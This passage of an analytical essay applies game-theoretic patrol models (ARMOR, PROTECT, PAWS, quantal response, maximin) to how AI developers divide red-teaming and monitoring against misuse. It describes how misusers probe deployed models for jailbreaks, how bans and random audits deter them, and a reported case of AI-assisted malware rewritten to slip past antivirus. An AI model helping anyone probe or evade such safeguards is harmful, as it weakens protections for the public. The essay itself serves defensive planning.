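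The third test, on crime, was smaller still. Two pairs of officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days. They issued five citations and made two arrests. The test had no comparison schedule, so it shows that officers could follow the plan, but not that the plan reduced crime.

The fare experiment suggests that an AI developer can compare two allocations in a few weeks if the misuse is frequent enough. Attempted fraud may be, but attempts to build biological weapons are much too rare.

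### Snares in Uganda

Poaching also leaves plenty of evidence. Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda at one point had only 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres, yet its rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses such records instead of expert guesses about what poachers want.

PAWS, as Perrault and colleagues describe it, divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts the chance of finding a snare in each from features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. A second program treats those predictions as the poachers' behaviour and searches for the routes on which rangers can expect to find the most snares, given that every patrol has to return to its post. A third fits the routes to the terrain, because rangers can't always walk from one square to the next.

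The early prediction model was only partly successful in Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda. Records of poaching were sparse for a park of that size, and a square with no recorded snares might contain some that rangers had missed. Later versions deal with this by training separate models for different levels of patrol effort and combining them.

In the first field test there, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that PAWS had marked as likely hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of past months. A second test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas, some with high predicted threat and some with low. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-threat areas.

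The tenfold difference is good evidence that the predictions are right. It doesn't show that the game-theoretic route planner improves on a simpler rule, such as sending rangers to the squares with the highest predicted threat. A count of snares also can't show whether poachers set fewer snares or moved elsewhere.

Removing a snare protects animals whether or not the poacher notices, unlike a patrol that works only by deterring poachers. Red teaming is more like removing snares, because once testers find a weakness and engineers fix it, the weakness is gone even if no attacker knew anyone was looking for it.

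### Which systems are still running?

The public record of use is patchy. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, counts ten years of ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, from 2008 to 2017, with the last four on an upgraded version from the vendor Avata. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that IRIS was still in use. They also report that the Coast Guard used PROTECT for ferry patrols in New York, Boston and Houston. Maya's calculations for PROTECT assumed six past years of use and projected four more.

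CREATE's *Transitioned Projects*, an undated list, describes several systems as if they were in current use. CREATE is the University of Southern California research centre that supported much of this work with money from the Department of Homeland Security. The list includes TRUSTS and GUARDS, a related system that it says helps allocate protection at over 400 American airports. In 2012, An and colleagues described GUARDS as still under evaluation. ASU News' *From homeland security hub to enduring legacy* (2025) reports that the department has since closed most of the university centres in the programme that included CREATE. None of these sources is recent enough to establish which of the patrol systems still run in 2026.

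PAWS has the clearest route to wide use. In 2020 its designers were building it into SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas used to record patrols. SMART's developers have since described a field test at a reserve in Belize. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that they are now combining SMART with a rival, EarthRanger, in a new platform called SERCA, which began development this year.

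### Net benefits in dollars

CREATE's researchers later assessed whether the patrol systems were worth their cost. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) summarises 25 such studies of homeland security research. The figures for the three patrol systems, in 2017 dollars, are as follows.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
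|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 studies, which is less surprising given how some of the products were chosen. Ten were selected after Coast Guard staff rated about 200 candidates by their likely impact and chance of reaching use, and Maya notes that the selection was not representative. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the combined net benefit of those ten at about $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million, and describes many of the inputs as highly uncertain. CREATE was also assessing systems it had helped to create, for the department that had paid for them. Outside reviewers checked the studies and responded favourably,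 but such a review is not equivalent to an independent evaluation.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, examined the airport patrols and the air marshals more closely and found large net benefits for both. Their method can estimate the value of a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level, which helps when attacks are rare. The method assumes rationality, and they acknowledge large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk. Even a large benefit from better scheduling would not show that the air marshals are worth their cost.

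Maya's breakdown for ARMOR shows how much an estimated benefit can depend on a single premise. Roughly 95% of the estimated benefit of about $3.18 million a year came from paying two patrol teams instead of four. The rest came from extra seizures of drugs and weapons, and the total included no prevented attacks.

The calculation counts the change as a saving at the same level of risk, which is correct only if two teams with ARMOR protect the airport as well as four did without it. Pita and colleagues' simulation gives some support for this, but only for attackers who behave as the model predicts. Maya's sensitivity analysis varies the amount of overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but not the assumption that two teams are as good as four. A developer that halved its cyber testing because a model predicted equal protection would be relying on the same kind of assumption.

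## What changes when attackers do not choose optimally?

ARMOR and IRIS both relied on the basic game's assumption that the attacker always picks the best target. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, give two reasons to drop it. A plan built for a perfectly rational attacker may do badly against someone who decides differently, and it ignores predictable human mistakes that a defender could exploit. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol scheduler, was apparently the first working system to drop the assumption.

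### Quantal response

PROTECT uses quantal response, a model in which attackers choose better options more often, but not always. If U_i is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, the probability of an attack on that target is

q_i = exp(λ · U_i) / Σ_j exp(λ · U_j)

where exp(*z*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*, and the sum runs over all the targets. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target.

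An and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can get a payoff of 0 from one option and 2 from another. The attacker takes the worse option about 27% of the time if λ is 0.5, 4.7% of the time if λ is 1.5, and 0.03% of the time if λ is 4. Mistakes are rarer when they lose the attacker more, because the odds depend on the gap between the payoffs.

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the attacker misjudges each payoff by a random amount and then picks the option that looks best. A high λ means small misjudgements. Because λ multiplies the payoffs, its value also depends on their units. If an analyst counts payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions.

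Even a little randomness in the attacker's choices can increase the defender's loss under an equilibrium plan. In the earlier example with four targets and two guards, the defender loses only 0.5 because the attacker breaks a four-way tie in the defender's favour. A quantal-response attacker picks each of the tied targets a quarter of the time, however high λ is, so the defender loses 2.08 on average.

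### Where PROTECT's 1.5 came from

With the payoffs for Boston, an attacker with λ = 4 nearly always hits the same target, and one with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised the designers to allow for a broad range of λ, and the designers chose 0.5 to 4. They computed the best patrol plan for each of several values, then scored every plan against attackers from the whole range, weighting each λ equally. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average score.

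The figure is therefore a compromise based on an expert guess, not a measurement of how terrorists choose. An and colleagues say that selecting λ remains complex.

In An and colleagues' simulations, the λ = 1.5 plan did better than a plan for perfectly rational attackers whenever the attackers' λ was between 0.5 and 4. Patrolling uniformly at random worked well only against attackers who also chose at random. The λ = 1.5 plan's advantage over the perfect-rationality plan grew when boats didn't keep to their schedules. When the simulations let each target's coverage drift by up to 0.1 or 0.2 from its intended value, the λ = 1.5 plan did better at every λ tested. The perfect-rationality plan leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender, so a random slip is likely to expose one of them. The λ = 1.5 plan usually has only one such target.

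These simulated attackers all followed quantal response, so the simulations measure how much worse a defender does by assuming the wrong λ. They can't show whether terrorists choose this way at all. PROTECT's field results can't show this either, because they include no attacks.

### Guards and treasures

Experiments with people are a better test. Yang and colleagues built an online game in which three guards protect eight gates, modelled on the terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player sees each gate's reward, its penalty and the chance that a guard is behind it, then opens one gate. Players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each point was worth one cent.

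The main experiment combined seven sets of payoffs with ten defensive plans, and at least 80 people played each combination. Fitting λ to an earlier group's choices gave 0.55, and the researchers also tried 0.76, from older data. On average across players, both quantal-response plans beat the cautious maximin plan in all seven sets of payoffs and the perfect-rationality plan in six. However, maximin generally had the best result against the single most damaging player, and its results varied least.

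Some players made choices that other methods gave little weight. In one game, about a tenth of players opened a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Two competing plans had left that gate almost unguarded.

A method called MATCH then outperformed quantal response without trying to predict attackers. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of what the attacker loses by making it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, asked whether a better behavioural model could outperform MATCH.

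Their model, subjective utility quantal response, keeps the formula but replaces the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

w₁ · coverage + w₂ · reward + w₃ · penalty

Choices by 33 people in ten games gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage deterred players about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. Nguyen and colleagues then compared predictions with actual choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. The new model's predictions did not differ significantly from the choices in 51% of these sets, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. The new model was much better, but it still failed the test in about half the sets.

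They then tested plans based on the new model against MATCH in 22 sets of payoffs. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins for each side.

| Players and game | Behavioural plan better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
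| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The behavioural plan won most clearly when its weights came from similar people playing a similar game. Its lead shrank when the researchers changed the players or the size of the game, and recovered when they fitted new weights to 388 choices from the larger game. MATCH also improved when the researchers gave it the same weighted sum and tuned its limit on losses. The behavioural plan won five times and lost three against that version in the original game with online workers. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what players care about, whichever method uses that knowledge.

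The 27 intelligence experts, current or former members of an elite Israeli unit, stood in for serious adversaries. Their fitted λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers. In the example with payoffs of 0 and 2, that difference would lower the rate of wrong choices only from about 18% to 14%. Against the experts, the behavioural plan did better than the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19. The experts were still far from perfect optimisers, although each played a short game without the weeks of preparation or the colleagues that a real group would have.

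### Attackers who learn from success

Players in Yang and colleagues' experiment got no feedback until the end, whereas a poacher soon finds out whether a snare worked. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) therefore ran a five-round game in *A Game of Thrones*. Each player placed a snare on a map of 25 squares guarded by nine rangers. The five rounds took 2.3 weeks on average, and about 38 people completed them all. Players went for a similar square 75% of the time after a success and 52% of the time after a failure.

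When the researchers first fitted the weighted-sum model to these games, the weight on coverage came out positive, which implausibly suggested that players were attracted to rangers. With that weight, the model's optimal plan is a fixed patrol that leaves some squares permanently open. The cause was probably how people perceive probability. Players treated low and medium chances of capture as lower than they were, and high chances as higher. Once the model allowed for this, the weight turned negative.

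Kar and colleagues built these findings into a model called SHARP. It scores each kind of square by subtracting failures from successes, dividing by the total number of attempts, and averaging the result over the rounds so far. A high score raises the predicted appeal of that kind of square in the next round. The adjustment starts at a quarter of full strength and reaches full strength after the fourth round, so that a few early results don't dominate the plan. For kinds of squares that no player has yet faced, SHARP uses scores from the five most similar kinds.

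Every run began with a maximin plan because there were no data to fit. In the second round, plans were based on the fitted models, and all of them except SHARP did significantly worse than staying with maximin. On one map, the corrected weighted-sum model scored −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. On another map, that model took five rounds to make up its losses, and two more elaborate models, one of which was the basis of the original PAWS, never did.

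Kar and colleagues attribute the early losses to the narrow range of coverage levels that players had seen. Players' choices within that range showed little about how they would react to other levels, so more data of the same kind would not have helped much.

Opportunistic criminals are even less like the patient planner of the basic game. A thief on a metro line may have no particular theft planned, and may move on to the next station after seeing an officer. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* tests several behavioural models in this setting. It finds that people distort probabilities in a way that contradicts prospect theory, as they did in the poaching game. In that theory, the best-known account of risky choice, people exaggerate small chances. The most accurate models combined the weighted sum with a distortion of probability.

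### Did the models predict real poachers?

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports a much harder test, using 13 years of rangers' records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. It compares CAPTURE, then the most advanced poaching model based on quantal response, with a simpler system called INTERCEPT, which takes a majority vote among five decision trees. Each tree is a set of short chains of yes-or-no questions about features such as terrain, animals and past patrols.

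Rangers had recorded poaching in 13% of the squares that CAPTURE marked as likely targets for 2015. The figure was 63% for INTERCEPT and would have been 11% for random guessing. However, INTERCEPT identified only 41% of the attacked squares, while CAPTURE identified 63%. CAPTURE sometimes marked most of the park as almost certain to be attacked, which is of little use to a small team of rangers. INTERCEPT also did better than CAPTURE on the 2014 data, by a smaller margin.

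Some apparent false alarms may be snares that rangers missed, but this problem affects both systems. The result counts against the behavioural models, which had done well in games with a few targets, known payoffs and thousands of recorded choices. None of these conditions held in the park.

However, INTERCEPT's success doesn't solve the allocation problem. A defender who plans to change patrols needs to know both where poachers usually strike and where they would go after the change, and a system can learn the first without learning the second.

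### The case for assuming the worst

A defender can avoid all this modelling by using a maximin plan, which guarantees the highest possible minimum payoff whatever attackers do. The plan requires the defender's own payoffs but no data on how attackers behave. However, it wastes effort on targets that attackers are unlikely to choose.

The four-target example illustrates the tradeoff. The second plan below is approximately the best for λ = 1.5, and the third is the cautious plan from the earlier discussion of ties.

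| Plan (coverage of targets 1 to 4) | Perfectly rational attacker | λ = 1.5 | λ = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67) | 0.50 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.67 |
| Tuned to λ = 1.5 (0.13, 0.46, 0.59, 0.82) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 3.44 |
| Maximin (0.29, 0.26, 0.45, 1.00) | 0.71 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

The figures are the defender's expected losses. In the column for a perfectly rational attacker, the equilibrium and maximin figures assume that ties break in the defender's favour.

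The tuned plan leaves target 1 almost open as a decoy, and about 81% of attackers with λ = 1.5 attack it. The defender does 0.39 better than under maximin. If λ is really 0.5, that advantage almost disappears, and an attacker set on target 4 does far more damage than under maximin. An AI developer who copied the decoy would test a minor harm category lightly in the hope of drawing misusers away from a serious one. This could work only if the same people would consider either kind of misuse.

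The experiments support behavioural models when attacks are frequent, individual losses are bearable and the defender can refit the model often. They support maximin at the start, before attackers have faced varied defences, and whenever a single bad outcome would be intolerable. Relying on the data gradually, as SHARP does, is a reasonable compromise for fraud. It makes little sense for biological weapons, because a series of successful attacks would do too much harm to be an acceptable way for a developer to learn.

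### What data could fit λ for AI misuse?

Estimating λ requires a record of attackers' choices, the protection they faced and the payoffs they expected. A developer's logs of blocked requests and banned accounts provide part of this record, but they leave out undetected misuse, much as rangers' records leave out snares the rangers did not find.

Payoffs are a deeper problem. A developer can infer only the product of λ and the payoffs from attackers' choices, so a careful attacker with little to gain can look the same as a careless one with a lot to gain. The Los Angeles Metro could look up the fare and the fine, but no equivalent figures exist for fraud, sabotage and terrorism, and their rewards don't share a common unit.

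Red-team exercises and bug bounties produce many attempts, but bounty participants work on the problems the bounty pays for, so their choices are weak evidence of how a criminal would choose between fraud and cyberattacks. A developer could get better evidence by changing its safeguards, for example by strengthening its fraud filters at different times in different places, and tracking how attempts shifted. This would provide the varied coverage that the early rounds of the poaching game lacked.

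Machine learning doesn't remove the need for such variation. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, note that researchers disagree about which model of human error best fits attackers. They trained a neural network to score defensive plans without being told the attacker's model or payoffs. For each game, the network learned from 5,000 simulated plays, each with a randomly chosen defensive plan. A developer that revises its testing budget a few times a year will never have 5,000 allocations to learn from.

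Quantal response is also harder to apply to harm categories than to airport terminals, because its predictions depend on the number of options, and the developer decides how many categories there are. Suppose fraud, cyberattacks and illegal drugs are equally attractive to an attacker, so that each gets a third of the attempts. If the developer splits fraud into two categories, each as attractive as the original, the formula gives fraud half of the attempts, although nothing about the attacker has changed.

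Casual misusers probably resemble the opportunistic thief. They try something and, if refused, give up or try something else. Organised groups can compare options, keep notes and return. But the Israeli experts' results suggest that skill alone may change λ less than expected, so a group's λ may not be much higher than a casual misuser's. A group's choice may also look irrational only because the developer has misjudged its aims, as when a ransomware gang ignores biology because it has no use for it.

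### Do AI agents make attackers more rational?

If λ reflects errors of judgement, anything that makes it easier for an attacker to test options should raise λ. Averaging *n* independent trials shrinks a random error by a factor of √*n*, so 16 trials of each option would raise λ roughly fourfold. In the example with payoffs of 0 and 2, an attacker who started at the online workers' λ of 0.77 would then choose wrongly about 0.2% of the time, down from about 18%.

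AI agents are well suited to searching for attacks by repeated trial, as the automated attackers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 tests already do. Those are defenders' tools, and few attackers could match OpenAI's computing resources, but a much smaller search could still correct many of the errors a person would make alone. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra implies that an agent could do much of this searching unsupervised.

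The effect should be strongest in cybersecurity, where an agent can quickly check whether an attempt has worked. It is harder to check whether a pathogen would spread or whether a victim will still believe a story next week. Safeguards also limit the search, since repeated attempts give a developer more chances to notice and ban the account.

These 2026 tests cover the search for weaknesses within a category and don't measure how attackers choose between categories. An agent that makes a fraudster better at fraud raises the payoff from fraud, which may make that person less likely to switch to another category. An agent that advised people on which crime pays best would make them more like the attacker in the basic game, but neither company's tests measure that. For now, the evidence justifies planning for near-optimal attackers within cybersecurity, but gives much less reason to assume that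 misusers as a whole will move to the category with the weakest safeguards.

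## What do attackers observe before they act?

In the basic security game, the attacker knows the odds of meeting a guard but not where the guards are today. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) describes this as the assumption behind the schedules for air marshals and Coast Guard boats. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the usual justification, which is that attackers watch a site long enough to estimate the odds but have to plan the attack before the defender draws that day's schedule.

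Real attackers may know less than this. Surveillance takes time, and plainclothes officers are hard to count. The riders in the Los Angeles fare test could not have learned the odds in three weeks. Other attackers may know more, because they can see what protection is in place when they choose. Attackers who know less cause patrol planners few problems. Those who can see the actual protection are harder to deal with, and people who probe a released AI model are in much the same position.

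### When the attacker has not seen the plan

If the attacker knows nothing about the defender's plan, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, as in the example of the guard and the thief. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching seems to face a dilemma. In the small ARMOR game, for example, the leader should mix A and B if the follower is watching, but always play A if not.

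The dilemma disappears in zero-sum games, where the Stackelberg, Nash and maximin plans are the same. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that part of this result also holds in some security games that are not zero-sum, where every Stackelberg plan is also the defender's plan in some Nash equilibrium. This is true if the attacker strikes only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group without covering the rest.

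The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the defender's Nash plans are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This changes how much the defender gains by covering each target, but a matching change in the attack probabilities cancels the effect, so the defender's equilibrium plans stay the same. The claim is a standard result for zero-sum games.

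The second step is to show that a Stackelberg plan also minimises the attacker's best payoff. If it didn't, the defender could add coverage to all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them equally attractive, and still more attractive than the rest. The attacker would choose from the same targets as before, but each would be better protected. The defender would therefore do better, so the original plan could not have been the best commitment. This argument needs the condition on schedules because the defender has to adjust the coverage of each target separately.

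In the earlier example with four targets and two guards, the equilibrium coverage is therefore the right plan whether or not the attacker has watched, but the defender's average loss differs. It is 0.50 when the attacker watches and breaks ties in the defender's favour, and 1.32 in the Nash equilibrium, where the attacker has not watched. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker hits targets 1 and 2 about 41% of the time each, target 3 about 14% and target 4 about 5%, and no other plan would reduce the defender's loss against those probabilities. The maximin plan puts a permanent guard on target 4, so outside zero-sum games it can differ from both equilibrium plans.

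Korzhyk and colleagues also considered a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker has seen the plan. If a Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, it remains an equilibrium plan whatever that probability is.

The dog patrols at Los Angeles airport meet the condition on schedules because each team covers one terminal, but air marshals don't because they fly round trips. Even so, Stackelberg plans were usually still Nash plans when Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With a single attack, fewer than 6% of the games in any setting were exceptions.

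Exceptions are much more common when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one example, a single guard protects three targets and the attacker hits two of them. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1, or 10 if the guard is there, and 3 from an attack on target 2 or 3, or nothing if the guard is there. If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two-thirds of the time at target 1, which is just enough to divert both attacks to targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding target 1 doesn't deter an attack there and reduces the loss by only 1. The guard should then split the time between targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 12.5.

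AI misuse can resemble this example, since one criminal group may want help with both phishing and malware. The benefit of strong safeguards in the most harmful category may then come largely from misusers noticing them and giving up, and that part of the benefit is lost if misusers never look.

### Attackers who watch a little

Most surveillance falls somewhere between complete knowledge and none. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, asked how much a defender loses by planning for a fully informed attacker when the real one has seen only *k* days of patrols. In a zero-sum game, the plan's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, so an attacker with less information can't do more damage. The defender only misses a chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the missed gain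 is at most of the order of

√( ln(*m* · *d* · *k*) / *k* )

where *m* is the number of resources and *d* is the number of targets that each can cover at once. The total number of targets doesn't matter.

The guarantee is weak when the attacker makes few observations. With one guard who covers one target at a time, the explicit bound in the proof is about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The guarantee also fails outside zero-sum games. In the counterexample, the Stackelberg plan covers two targets equally and relies on the attacker to break the tie in the defender's favour. An attacker with a finite sample rarely sees an exact tie, and half the time attacks the target that is worse for the defender. A slight shift in coverage largely removes this fragility, described earlier, if the attacker has enough observations to notice the shift.

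A defender might instead try to exploit the attacker's limited information. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about the patrols, updates it after a fixed number of observations and then attacks. More observations don't always help this attacker. In one example, a single guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99. With the best plan, the defender loses 0.497 on average if the attacker observes once, but 0.469 if the attacker observes twice.

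An attacker who looks twice often sees the guard once at each target. The attacker then concludes that both are equally protected and attacks the slightly more valuable one, so the defender can benefit by guarding that target about 61% of the time. But an attacker who knows the true probabilities would attack the other target, and the defender would lose 0.60. A plan that depends on the exact number of looks is a poor choice unless the defender has excellent intelligence about the attacker.

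*Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who decides when to stop watching. Each look has a cost, which can include the risk of getting caught. Later looks change the attacker's beliefs less, so eventually another look isn't worth its cost. The number of looks is at most roughly the largest difference that protection makes to the attacker's payoff, divided by the cost of a look.

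In all these models, the attacker learns about the odds of protection from past patrols. In *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), the attacker instead finds out whether particular targets are protected right now, for instance by approaching one or through an insider. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), on computer networks, compares several levels of attacker knowledge, from uncertain beliefs to full observation of the defender's latest actions. It treats full observation as a pessimistic case that could arise if the defender has failed to keep its actions secret, but attackers of a public AI model normally have something close to it.

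### What a misuser can see

People outside a company can't see how it divided its red-teaming hours, but they have little need to. The division affects them only through the safeguards it produced, and anyone with an account can test those by sending a request and seeing whether the model refuses. System cards offer further clues. For instance, Anthropic's account of how Trajectory Labs' testers made progress also gives a misuser a place to start. When someone posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

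Skilled attackers already probe other defences in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes an operation that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. With AI's help, the operators monitored which of their malicious programs antivirus tools had begun to catch, and those programs were then rewritten without human effort until they slipped past again.

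An attacker learns less from probing a model than from watching a guard post. A refusal shows only that one wording failed, and another might work. A success reveals a gap only to someone who can recognise a correct answer. A hacker can test an answer by running the code, but a would-be bioterrorist without training may be unable to tell a sound protocol from a flawed one, so probing leaves that person less certain than the hacker.

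Misusers can probe a model freely unless the developer penalizes them, and the main penalty it can impose is a ban. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The newer total covers breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions as well as harmful use, so it doesn't show how many misusers the company caught or how many probes they made before being caught.

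A ban deters probing only to the extent that replacing the account is expensive. Suppose a new account costs $20 and one probe in ten leads to a ban, so each probe costs $2 on average. If getting past the safeguards is worth $10,000 to a fraudster, the rule about costly surveillance gives a maximum of about 5,000 probes. If half the probes led to a ban, the maximum would still be about 1,000. Identity checks that make a new account hard to get could therefore deter more probing than faster bans. Neither measure works for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can test it on a private computer.

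### Patrols change daily, but fixes stay in place

A patrol schedule and a red-teaming plan differ most in the order of events. The police set the probability of guarding each target, the attacker commits to a target, and then a random draw decides where the guards stand that day. A developer that picked its testing priorities at random would make the draw first, then test the model, fix the weaknesses it found, and release the model. Misusers would choose what to attack after the release, when they could probe the finished model.

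In the guard and thief example, the guard's random plan, with three-quarters of the time at the front door, held the thief to an average of 0.75. But a thief who can see where the guard is standing always takes the other door, gaining 1 when the guard is at the front and 3 when the guard is at the side, or 1.5 on average. Randomising is then worse for the guard than always watching the front, which loses 1.

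Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, analysed a model closer to the developer's problem. A defender divides a budget in any proportions among targets, which can also stand for types of attack, such as nuclear and biological. The first dollar spent on a target reduces the chance of a successful attack more than later dollars do. The attacker sees the spending and picks a target, but the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. In this model, neither side has any reason to randomise.

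Suppose that every 100 hours of testing halves the chance that an attack in a category succeeds, and that without testing every attack succeeds. A developer has 200 hours for two equally harmful categories. If it splits them evenly, attacks in either category succeed half the time. If it picks one category by coin toss and spends all 200 hours there, attacks succeed 25% of the time in that category and 100% of the time in the other. An attacker who has to choose blindly would then succeed 62.5% of the time, while one who can probe both categories would find the untested one and always succeed.

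Bier makes an exception for air marshals. A marshal can't be divided between flights, so the service has to leave some flights unprotected and keep secret which ones. Some testing is also hard to divide, because a team may need weeks to build a test environment before it finds anything. It could therefore make sense to concentrate on one category at a time, but choosing the category at random doesn't help if misusers can discover which one was chosen.

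Randomising the red-teaming plan therefore does very little to deter outsiders. A company can still use unpredictable tests to check whether its engineers have fixed a general weakness or only the examples they knew about. OpenAI's practice of keeping one attacker model out of training serves this purpose.

Randomness can deter misusers when the random choice comes after they have committed to an attack. For example, if reviewers audit a random 2% of exchanges, a misuser who needs 50 exchanges to finish a task has about a 64% chance that a reviewer will see at least one. The misuser can't find out in advance which exchanges reviewers will read. Changing the monitoring rules from week to week has a similar effect, because a jailbreak that worked one week may lead to a ban the next. Both measures depend on reviewers recognising misuse, which is hard if each exchange looks innocent. They also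 use staff time that could go to red teaming, so a developer should budget for all three together.

### What should a developer disclose?

Bier found that the defender in this model does better by announcing its defences than by hiding them. A defender who announces can always choose the plan it would have used in secret, and may be able to choose a better one that steers attackers towards less harmful targets. If attackers have other uses for their time, visible defences may persuade some not to attack. The advantage depends on having a good plan, so a defender who has protected the wrong targets may prefer to keep its defences secret.

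Bier still thought secrecy could be justified in some cases. An attacker who does not know which targets are valuable may infer it from how heavily the defender protects them. Some hackers also prefer well-defended systems because breaking into one brings prestige, and the same is probably true of some people who write jailbreaks. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews a wider set of reasons for concealment. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled cyber deterrence and found that a defender can gain by sending noisy signals about its defences. The signals deter attacks in some equilibria, but in another the defender gains by attracting more of them.

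Spending can also reveal a weakness. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows which sites are vulnerable and an attacker who doesn't. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may show the attacker that the site is weak. If weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender generally does best to spend the same way whichever sites are weak. If weak sites are easier to improve, spending more on them may be worth the risk of revealing them.

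An AI developer would face this problem if it found a serious gap in its biology safeguards and then published a sudden rise in biology testing. It should usually test and fix the gap anyway, because a neglected category is likely to be easy to improve at first, and the fix can be in place before anyone reads about the extra testing hours. Publishing the hours on a regular timetable, and only after the fix, would remove most of the signal.

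Publishing the hours spent on each category would show misusers where testing was thinnest. In fraud or cybersecurity, they could learn much the same thing from a few days of probing, so keeping the hours secret protects little. Secrecy may protect more in biology, where probing is riskier and its results are harder to judge. Publishing details of an unfixed jailbreak would save a misuser the whole search. A reasonable policy is to publish the hours but withhold those details until testing shows that the fix works.

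Active deception looks less promising. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) found that secrecy and deception can make defence more cost-effective, sometimes for more than one period. But attackers in that game learn from the results of earlier attacks as well as from the defender's signals. People who misuse an AI model get such results within seconds, so a developer that exaggerated its safeguards could not expect the deception to last.

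### Attackers who mislead a defender

Developers also observe attackers. A developer that adjusts its testing according to recorded misuse is learning from people who may want to mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who works out the attacker's payoffs by trying different plans and watching how the attacker responds.

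In their example, one guard protects targets A and B, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from A, 1 from B and nothing if caught. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time. Both targets then offer the attacker an average gain of 0.75, and the tie is broken in the defender's favour, so the attacker hits A and the defender loses 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to guard both targets equally. When the attacker hits A after the learning period, the attacker's average gain is 1.5 and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

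Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any payoffs can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to its maximin plan. The defender could have computed that plan without any data, so it gains nothing from learning. The proof does not account for what the attacker gives up by deceiving the defender during the learning period. It also requires the attacker to keep up the imitation afterwards, because a sudden change of behaviour would expose the deception.

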